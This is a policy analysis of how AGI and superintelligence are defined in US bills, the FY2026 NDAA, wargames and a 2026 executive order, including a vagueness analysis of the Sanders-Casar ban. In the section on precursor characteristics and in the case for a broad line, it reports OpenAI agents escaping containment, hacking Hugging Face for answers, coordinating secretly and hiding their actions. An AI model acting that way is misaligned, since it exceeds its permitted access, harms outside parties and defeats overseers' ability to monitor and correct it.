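The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting of policymakers and outside experts that included Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants considered AGI a contested concept but broadly agreed that AI could pose serious economic and security risks. They expected those risks to emerge as systems became more capable rather than at a single milestone. Several AI companies already tie extra precautions to tests for particular dangerous abilities.

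### When the definition changes the advice

Definitions can also affect what people advise a president to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of a set of wargames that Sarma and colleagues cite and date to 2024. In six runs of a game called Two Moonshots, players advised the president in a simulated White House meeting. They first read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support, saying it had passed a performance threshold that represented AGI.

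The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Somebody who pictures a very good office assistant might accept months of meetings between agencies, but not somebody who pictures a machine that can redesign itself in weeks. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

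Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in a companion report on another game. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, play for two hours without preparation while notetakers record the discussion. Girven, writing for the team that runs the games, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year.

At that size, six runs would involve between 60 and 96 people, which is enough to show that the problem can occur but not to estimate how often. The players also brought their own definitions, so some may have favored a fast response from the start and settled on a view of AGI that justified it. If RAND had assigned definitions at random and the advice had still differed, there would be much stronger evidence that the definitions affected the advice.

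In the companion game, by contrast, players faced a massive cyberattack, and their advice varied with whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Investigators could determine who was responsible using evidence from the affected networks, and a definition of AGI would not have helped them.

### Which risk questions need a definition

A committee can ask about many AI risks without mentioning AGI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The panel also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can later check those forecasts against the FBI's figures.

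Such questions still need careful wording. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. One more sentence in the question could clarify whether restrictions after release count, but nobody has been able to settle the definition of AGI so easily.

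On unemployment, a committee could spend years tracking how much human work AI can do without deciding at what percentage it becomes AGI.

Nobody can say when AGI will arrive, whether China will reach it first, or how much of the total risk comes from it without defining it. Deciding whether a law restricting AGI would cover a particular model also requires a definition. If a committee works with several definitions, it should put all of them to the same experts, so that any difference in the answers comes from the wording and not from the choice of experts. The Pentagon will have to decide how to handle the definition in a report to Congress due in January 2027.

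## AGI in federal bills and laws that order studies and plans

The Pentagon must give Congress that report under a defense law that mentions AGI four times without defining it. Other federal texts, starting with a bill from 2017, do define AGI, but their definitions differ widely. One requires only that a system have the potential to match people at most mental tasks, while another requires it to beat the best of them at everything. All of these texts set up committees, order reports or recommend spending, and none prohibits anything.

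### The "notional future" system of 2017

In December 2017, almost five years before ChatGPT, members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in the House and the Senate. Todd Young, who later helped write the Roadmap, was one of the Senate sponsors and announced the bill in *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

The House version of the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* defines AGI as a "notional future artificial intelligence system" whose "apparently intelligent behavior" is at least as advanced as a person's across "the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors." Taken literally, "notional future" excludes every existing system, including any AGI once it is built. A law-firm article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, called the definition "nice but unnecessary" on the grounds that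 AGI was not going to happen any time soon.

The word "apparently" is more useful, because it lets people judge a system by its behavior without first deciding whether a machine can really think or feel. The bill also requires emotional and social ability, so an AI that outperformed every physicist but was very bad at calming a frightened child would not count as AGI. No later federal definition discussed here has this requirement.

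The bill also defined narrow AI, with examples such as translation and image recognition. ChatGPT would fit neither definition, because it handles too many kinds of tasks to be narrow and is no longer notional. The bill proposed an advisory committee at the Commerce Department that could revise the definitions as it saw fit. The committee would have had 19 voting members from universities, industry, civil society and labor, and 540 days to report. None of its listed study topics mentions AGI, so it could have finished its report without using the AGI definition.

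LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead, with no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee. Congress reused much of the wording of the bill's definition of ordinary AI in the 2018 defense authorization act, but left out the definition of AGI. The Pentagon still uses the 2018 act's definition of AI.

### A Manhattan Project without a finish line

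*U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024) contains the next definition. It was published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation in the commission's annual report that year was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." (The version The Washington Times (2024) quoted that month had "usurp" instead of "surpass.") The two halves set different standards. An AI that tied with the world's best mathematician, lawyer and military planner would satisfy the first half but fail the second, which is closer to a definition of superintelligence.

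The commission also wrote that AGI is "generally defined" this way, which is wrong. OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" both set a much lower bar. A member of Congress who relied on the commission's text would have thought that experts agreed on a very demanding definition.

This matters more for a spending program than for a study. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch." Kuiken also brought up the Apollo program. Apollo succeeded when astronauts walked on the Moon and came home, and the Manhattan Project was finished when a bomb worked. A program to beat the sharpest minds at every task has no such clear endpoint, because a skeptic can always find a task that somebody still does better. A contractor who wanted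 to be paid could also choose a looser definition and announce success. Officials would need a test to decide whether the program had succeeded, and the commission didn't suggest one.

### Senator Rounds's definition

Mike Rounds, another of the Roadmap's four senators, introduced a more modest bill on July 31, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee to study where the technology was heading, what adversaries were doing, and how the military might use AGI or defend against it.

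The bill defines AGI broadly, as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks." It distinguishes these from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

The word "potential" broadens the definition most. A system doesn't have to match humans yet, and the bill includes no test for what it might do later. Even a finished model's potential depends on the software people build around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. If potential also includes further training, an optimist could count nearly any frontier model since GPT-4. Still, a committee that is supposed to plan ahead needs some such word, because otherwise it would have nothing to study until AGI arrived.

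"Match or exceed" covers everything from a system that barely equals people to a superintelligence, and the military would need quite different plans for each. An AI as good as a typical staff officer mainly raises questions of staffing and cost. If an AI can out-think every officer, the main question is whether commanders can still check its advice. "Human intelligence" also doesn't specify which humans. Matching the average recruit at reading satellite images is much easier than matching an analyst with twenty years' experience.

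"Most" presumably means more than half, but the bill, like OpenAI's charter, doesn't specify the full set of tasks. If the Pentagon wrote a list of 100, probably heavy on logistics and intelligence analysis, a system that matched people at 51 of them and failed at the other 49 would qualify. The word "cognitive" does settle an old argument about whether AGI must be able to do physical work, since it limits the definition to mental tasks.

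The exclusion of narrow systems is the only part of the bill's definition that clearly rules anything out. Software that finds tanks in aerial photographs is not AGI under the bill, even if it finds them better than any person. GPT-6 Astra probably meets the bill's definition, but it falls far short of the one the US-China Commission published eight months before the bill.

### What Congress enacted

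S. 2604 never became law on its own, but the final National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, included its committee. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the bill as related to the Senate's defense bill for that year. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a copy of the enacted section in a database of AI laws, shows that much of the proposal changed before enactment.

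| | S. 2604 | Enacted section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | Advanced AI capabilities, including AGI |
| Strategy | How the Pentagon should adopt AGI | How it should adopt, govern and oversee "advanced or general purpose" AI, taking account of risk |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails that preserve human decision-making, and ways for people to override AI |
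| Money | Required resources, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, personnel and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |

The leadership and dates stayed the same. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to set it up, and the committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. Its authority ends at the end of 2027.

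The enacted section does not define AGI. It takes its definition of AI from the 2018 defense act, and it also defines "innovation ecosystem," a term that matters only for choosing some of the committee's members. Officials could borrow Rounds's wording for AGI, but Congress dropped it and nothing obliges them to use it. They could also choose another definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, for example, uses a description from IBM that requires AI to match or exceed people "across any task," which is much stricter than Rounds's "most."

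However, much of the committee's work no longer depends on the definition of AGI. Its first duty is to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. This duty can cover systems that are not AGI, which helps the committee address dangers that appear before AGI does. But it is unclear what date "existing" refers to. If it is the day the law took effect, the duty covers GPT-6 Astra. If the date moves with each release, Astra stopped being covered once OpenAI finished it, and the duty only ever applies to models that have not been built yet.

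Two other duties concern "advanced or general purpose" AI, a phrase that is easy to misread. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) summarizes those duties as covering "AGI." But an ordinary chatbot is general-purpose without being AGI, so the committee should examine how tools that soldiers can already use affect their commanders. A committee that followed the summary might leave that out.

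Congress was more precise in another section of the same law. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the Pentagon must assess every "major" AI system it uses, meaning any system used by at least 500 people in the department each year. Systems still in research or testing are exempt. The number of users is easy to check, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have only a few. A law needs a threshold like this when it requires an agency to assess particular systems, but not when it tells the agency to think about the future.

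### Whether the committee has met

Nobody outside the government seems to know whether the Pentagon met the April 1 deadline. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the committee existed or had met. They don't treat this as a bad sign, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step.

They worry more about the committee's resources. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon. If the committee meets once every three months, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and members could easily send subordinates who lack the authority to settle disputes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's priorities may not help either. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect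 alignment."

In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sent Hegseth a letter requesting a staff briefing within 60 days and proposing questions for the committee. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter. Banks asked how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, how much total computing power each country uses for training, whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data center, and whether AI that improves AI could give one side a lasting lead. The letter mentions "so-called artificial general intelligence" only in a question about how China thinks about it, and the Pentagon could answer nearly all of Banks's questions without defining the term.

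The January report must include an unclassified part, and the deputy secretary must publish it. Readers can then see which definition of AGI the committee used, if any.

### AGI in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

Supporters of more AGI planning tried again in March 2026. With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan national security bills, asked senators to add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's yearly report on China's military. It also wanted the Pentagon's chief AI officer to study threats from AGI.

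In June, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina filed a much longer proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to run wargames, write crisis plans and monitor China's progress. The US-China Commission had recommended paying for a crash program to build AGI, but Harrigan's amendment would first have the Pentagon assess whether a secure, military-led project was worth having and what it would need.

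Harrigan's definition covers AI systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains." The listed domains include chemical, biological and nuclear applications, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The list suits a defense department because it is closer to a list of dangers than to a measure of general intelligence. But it also includes "model autonomy," which has no obvious human experts. A tester could measure how long a model works without help, but could not judge whether it does so better than a professional.

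The amendment would also order the Pentagon to write its own tiered definitions and keep them up to date. The tiers could work like Google DeepMind's levels, with each tied to abilities that matter for security. Officials could then report, for example, that China had reached the second tier but not the third, without arguing over whether it had AGI.

In an amendment to the same bill, Representative Valerie Foushee, also of North Carolina, called for a review of catastrophic and other significant risks from the military's use of "advanced artificial intelligence." That term does not require the reviewers to decide what AGI is.

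The AI provisions that drew attention in the two chambers' bills dealt with subjects other than AGI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee text centered on autonomous weapons and human judgment, and Basumallik and colleagues single out weapons, procurement and adversaries' AI. The House passed its version, but MeriTalk reported in July that a Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50–46. The Senate text was still the committee's version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A later text dated December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no section on AGI in its research title, where Harrigan wanted to put one.

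### How the definitions compare

| Text | Scope | Compared with | Required breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act (2017) | Future systems only | "A person" | The range of cognitive, emotional and social behavior |
| US-China Commission (2024) | Systems that perform at the required level | The sharpest human minds | Every task |
| S. 2604 (2025) | Systems with the potential to reach the required level | "Human intelligence" | Most cognitive tasks |
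| NDAA section 1535 (enacted 2025) | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Harrigan amendment (2026) | Systems that perform at the required level | Human experts | A wide variety of domains, especially dangerous ones |

Only section 1535 is law, and its lack of a definition of AGI is tolerable because no company has to stop doing anything if the committee calls its model AGI. The section also lists topics that officials can start studying without a definition, such as AI agents, new chip designs and the infrastructure for larger systems.

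Reports that define AGI differently can seem to conflict even when they agree on the evidence. Suppose the Pentagon's January report concludes that China is three years from AGI, and an intelligence agency says fifteen. If the Pentagon used Rounds's definition and the agency used the US-China Commission's, the two could agree about every Chinese laboratory and chip. Senators would see a dispute over the evidence and might order a third study to resolve it. A change in definition could also mislead readers of a single series of reports. A proposal from With Honor Action would have had the Pentagon report on China's progress every year. If a new author replaced "most" tasks with "all" in the definition, China would seem to have moved further from AGI.

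Congress could easily fix this by requiring each report to state its definition and repeat its main estimates under one or two others. Harrigan's tiers would do more if every agency used them, but the amendment describes them as internal to the Pentagon.

Spending is harder to correct afterward. When the Pentagon buys an aircraft, the contract specifies requirements such as range and payload, which inspectors can check before the government pays. Under S. 2604, the committee would have considered purchase commitments and loan guarantees for AGI, but inspectors could not have used the bill's definition, because a supplier could deliver a system with the "potential" to match people and claim to have met the terms. Congress removed those financing options from the final law. If it restores them or adopts the US-China Commission's program, the contracts will need a list of tasks and a passing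 score.

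## Bills that would ban or restrict superintelligence

Since September 2025, senators have also introduced two bills that define artificial superintelligence and carry heavy penalties. The penalties in one bill don't depend on the definition, and the other bill would make it a crime to build superintelligence.

### S. 2938 and its separate trigger

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of the following characteristics. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks." It can also "potentially exhibit the capacity"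 to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

This definition requires only human-level performance, so it describes an autonomous AGI that might escape control more than an AI far beyond human ability. Because it requires all three characteristics, it would exclude an AI that could do most professional desk work but stopped after each answer to wait for the next question. The part about self-modification excludes much less, because of the words "potentially" and "plausibly." A developer would struggle to prove that a good coding agent could never rewrite some of the software that runs it.

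This loose definition would not put anyone at legal risk, because the bill's duties depend on training compute, which companies can check in their own records. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying such a model without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

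The definition of superintelligence affects only what the program would study. The department would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. It would also develop options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise." An official who defines superintelligence loosely might propose nationalizing AI companies too early, but Congress could reject the proposal.

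Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors and no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The bill's program could also become law through a March 2026 draft by U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, since the draft's section headings match those of S. 2938.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much stricter bill on September 3, 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

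According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that meets either of two clauses. The human-level clause covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks," and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The disempowerment clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government."

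People who violated the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty," which usually means the government dissolves the company. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, and this part has a much clearer trigger. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a threshold that frontier models of 2026 almost certainly exceed. The pause would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The end of the pause would be hard to identify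 because government departments almost always have vacancies. Congress could also make the pause permanent by never funding the staff.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like S. 2938, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

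### What the ban covers depends on the version

The sponsors have described the ban in different ways. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, came out on the same day as the summary but refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence." Sanders wrote on X that superintelligence was "an artificial mind smarter than any human." Stan reports that the text introduced three weeks later covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks, and Cappelletti describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability." Both reporters paraphrase the bill, so their descriptions may be narrower or broader than its text.

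A hypothetical example shows how much these words matter. Suppose testers compare an AI with people on 100 kinds of mental work, using people who do each kind for a living. The AI does better than them on 15, equally well on 45 and worse on 40.

| Version | Level the AI must reach | Required breadth | Does it cover the invented system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary (Sanders and Casar) | Match or exceed people | A broad range | Almost certainly, with 60 of 100 |
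| Press release (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) | Surpass human intelligence | Not stated | Unclear |
| Sanders's post (Axios) | Smarter than any human | Not stated | No |
| Introduced text (Stan) | Beat people | Most domains or tasks | No, with 15 of 100 |
| Introduced text (Cappelletti) | Exceed human cognitive ability | Not stated | Unclear |

Under the summary, the people who built this system could go to prison. Under Stan's description of the introduced text, they would have broken no law unless the system met the disempowerment clause or another part of the bill. (S. 2938 would count the system as matching people across most tasks, but would then require the other two characteristics.)

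The human-level clause in the summary effectively defines AGI, because the word "match" removes the usual distinction between AGI and superintelligence. Senator Rounds's bill defined AGI with the same phrase, "match or exceed," but required it across "most" cognitive tasks, and the summary's "a broad range" could be fewer than most. Rounds wanted the Pentagon to plan how to adopt such systems, while under the summary's wording a federal agency would supervise their destruction.

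### The clauses applied to GPT-6 Astra

Whether GPT-6 Astra would be illegal under the summary depends mostly on what "human" means. A typical adult can't debug a database, translate a contract into Japanese or solve a calculus problem. Astra can do all of these, so a prosecutor who compared it with a typical adult would have a strong case that it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Even the narrower wording that Stan reports might cover Astra by the same comparison, because a typical adult can't do most kinds of professional work.

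The defense would instead compare Astra with professionals, and could cite its mixed results on Epoch AI's work tasks. The prosecution could reply that "a broad range" doesn't mean every part of a job. It could even make an argument about GPT-5, which earned full marks on two of the cognitive profile's ten abilities. The summary doesn't determine which side is right.

The words "can easily be modified" make the clause even broader. Changing the harness is an easy modification that a customer could make, and it greatly raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer would therefore have to consider both the model it had trained and what other people's software might add to it.

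Astra probably doesn't meet the disempowerment clause. Its hacking ability would help someone trying to overthrow a government, but planning and completing a takeover would take far more. The "undermining" standard is easier to meet. A model that stole secrets from a federal agency, or wrote propaganda that persuaded many people not to pay their taxes, would arguably undermine the government without disempowering anybody.

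Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors may well not want to outlaw every model as capable as Astra. But a court would start with the text of the statute, and the wording in the summary could cover models that millions of people already use.

### The precursor characteristics

The bill also covers signs that a system is approaching superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests monitoring more than a ban. The September 3 summary describes something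 in between, an agency that supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Depending on which approach applied, a developer whose model had one precursor characteristic might face a criminal charge, a closer inspection or an order to fix the model.

These characteristics are easier to test than superintelligence, but each needs a threshold. A ban on the capacity to deceive would cover poker programs, which have bluffed human players for years, and any chatbot, since all of them can write a convincing lie for a novelist. The sponsors presumably meant something closer to the incident that Axios describes, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers, and tried to hide what they had done. A law could single out that behavior by covering only systems that deceive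 their own operators without being told to.

"Uplift" has to be measured against a baseline, because a model that explains basic virology helps a novice but not a professional virologist. "Self-modification" could mean anything from editing a settings file to retraining the model's own weights. Experts could settle these questions for a particular test more easily than agree on what counts as human-level intelligence.

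### Would the ban be void for vagueness?

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can refuse to enforce a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it prohibits or that invites arbitrary enforcement. For federal laws, the doctrine comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law.

The Supreme Court applied both tests in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. A federal law required at least fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and prosecutors counted Johnson's conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun as one of the three. They relied on a clause that covered any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another."

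To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether the danger was serious enough. The Court had tried four times to explain how to do this, and lower courts still disagreed. Although some crimes would obviously have met the standard, the Court struck down the clause because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk and no clear level at which a risk became serious.

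The human-level clause has the same two problems. Judges would have no agreed way to compare an AI with people, and no set number of tasks that makes a range "broad." An engineer about to start a training run might expect the model to match accountants and programmers but not lawyers or scientists, and couldn't tell from the clause whether the run would be a crime. An administration could also enforce the clause arbitrarily, by charging a company it disliked and ignoring a rival with a nearly identical model.

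Prosecutors would have a good reply about finished models. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant did. A jury could look at a real model's test results instead of imagining an ordinary model. If the model outperformed the best people in nearly every field, its developer would have trouble claiming confusion, as Rudy Stanko had in the reckless driving case. The reply is weaker for the ban on development, because an engineer has to decide whether to proceed before any results exist.

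The phrase "can easily be modified" would probably work better. A commenter in the forum discussion *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome* quotes a US ban on large ammunition magazines, which covered devices that could be "readily restored or converted" to hold more than ten rounds. Courts have handled similar wording in machine-gun cases by asking how much time, skill and equipment the conversion takes, and they could ask the same about AI. But the phrase would still be vague, because whether a modified AI matches people across a broad range of tasks is harder to determine than how many rounds a magazine holds.

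The disempowerment clause is the one most like the law in *Johnson*, because a jury would have to imagine the AI trying to take over the world and decide whether it would succeed. Nobody can run that test, and the bill's summary doesn't include a substitute such as the presumption in the draft superintelligence treaty.

Courts prefer to narrow a vague law when they can, and they could use the bill's title to do so. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a chemical weapons law against a woman who put irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. The law's definition seemed broad enough to cover her, but the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she did using a chemical weapon. A judge could conclude that an AI as good as a competent accountant is not what people mean by "superintelligence." That reading might keep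 the ban from being struck down, but the ban would no longer cover human-level models.

If a court struck down the human-level clause, it could leave the rest of the law in force. The pause would probably survive, because developers can count operations in advance. The pause, the least disputed part of the bill, might then restrict companies more than the ban in the bill's title.

### The case for a broad line

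Supporters can fairly say that wrongly permitting a model nobody can control is worse than wrongly stopping a harmless one. Stopping a harmless model may make patients wait longer for a new drug, but there may be no chance to correct the other mistake. Sanders compares AI development to racing toward a cliff and says the right response is to "hit the brakes." Cappelletti quotes AI company employees who support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

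Drawing the line at human level also leaves a margin for error. Malo Bourgon told the Senate in 2023 that progress would not stop near that level, and developers can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. If the ban began only at clearly superhuman ability, a company could aim just below the line and overshoot. Bourgon's argument supports the word "match," but if legislators drew the line there deliberately, it would be more honest to call the bill a ban on AGI.

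The incidents that the sponsors cite are a strong argument for rules on containment and precursor characteristics, but a weaker one for a legal threshold based on how much an AI can do compared with people. The sponsors' press release says that OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. These agents were dangerous because they broke restrictions and coordinated in secret, which they could do without matching people at most mental work.

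Supporters also hope that a regulator could refine a rough definition later. According to the summary, the new agency would have expert advisers and write rules for advanced AI, but the summary does not mention any power to change what counts as superintelligence. Without that power in the statute, an agency could publish its own interpretation, but judges would not have to follow it. A later administration could also withdraw an assurance that a model was legal. S. 2938 lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. This process protects developers from sudden changes but would be slow.

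Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence would lift it once certain conditions were met. Sanders's earlier draft, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The September bill, by contrast, would make the ban permanent. The moratorium draft has a far simpler trigger, the construction of a new data center, which an inspector can easily see.

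### Objections from ITIF and the Alliance for Secure AI

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the bill on the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that AI already brings tangible benefits in medicine, science and productivity, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative" (ITIF, 2026). Castro wants safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of more capable systems. He also warns that China would keep developing them even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China an advantage and do nothing to eliminate the risks.

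The strength of the first objection depends on the definition. If the ban covers anything that matches people across a broad range of tasks, it could stop models that make an accountant's or a drug researcher's work cheaper. If it covers only systems that surpass everyone at nearly everything, most of the benefits Castro lists could still come from models that remained legal. The pause is a separate problem because it would delay more capable models of either kind until the new department was ready.

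The objection about China doesn't depend on the definition. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but their ban would apply whether or not China signed one. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry had objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Still, Castro goes too far in claiming that a ban would do nothing about the risks. President Trump said that week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot." If so, stopping American companies would at least delay the first superintelligence anywhere, though it would also give China time to catch up.

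The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes the danger seriously, also declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for pushing Congress to act but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right." In his remarks in Roll Call, he didn't explain what that approach would be. Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Such a deal would need a more precise definition than the summary's, since inspectors from two rival governments would have to agree on whether a system met it.

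### How Congress could repair the definition

The smallest fix would be to replace "match or exceed" with "substantially exceed," and "a broad range" with a published list of tasks and a passing score. The bill would then ban what its title describes. But the ban would also apply later, and a system could become capable of dangerous hacking or weapons design long before it reached the passing score.

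Another option is to ban specific capabilities. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argues that a law must prohibit the precursors of a catastrophe, because a ban defined by human extinction can't apply until no one is left to enforce it. This criticism only partly fits the disempowerment clause, which covers what a system *could* do and so allows earlier action. The essay's model is nuclear arms control, which uses quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its examples of AI equivalents are unaided replication, large-scale resource acquisition, and systematic deception.

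Such a list would give developers better notice than "a broad range of domains or tasks." But the nuclear comparison is of limited help, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and have no comparable way to measure deception. The essay also proposes strict liability, under which a developer would be guilty even without intending or knowing about the violation. Companies could not escape liability by claiming ignorance, but the ban would be easier to challenge as vague. Congress could instead impose civil fines regardless of intent or knowledge and reserve prison for people who knowingly cross a listed threshold.

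A third fix would be to follow the model of drug law. Federal law lists controlled substances by name and lets the government add new ones, so a chemist can check the list. An AI department could likewise designate a model, or a test result, as superintelligence and give the developer a date by which to stop using it. Developers could not then claim they didn't know about the ban. The weakness is that an AI model may do its worst damage before the department has heard of it, whereas banning a drug can still prevent later harm because chemists could make the drug again.

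Requiring advance approval would deal with that problem better, and the Sanders-Casar bill already contains most of the necessary provisions. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Congress could make it a crime to train an advanced model without approval or to depart from the approved plan, and drop the separate crime of building superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that a company lacked approval or violated its terms. The department would still need criteria for rejecting plans, and a bad rejection could waste years of a company's work, but the company could challenge it in court before anyone faced prison.

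## The 2026 order renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order doesn't ban or fund anything. Its definition is clearer than most definitions of AGI because it borrows a statute's definition of AI, but the new name already had a different meaning.

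### What agencies must change

Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that this requirement applies only to new material. Statutes keep the words "artificial intelligence," as do existing regulations, contracts, grants and earlier presidential orders, unless someone with the authority to amend them does so.

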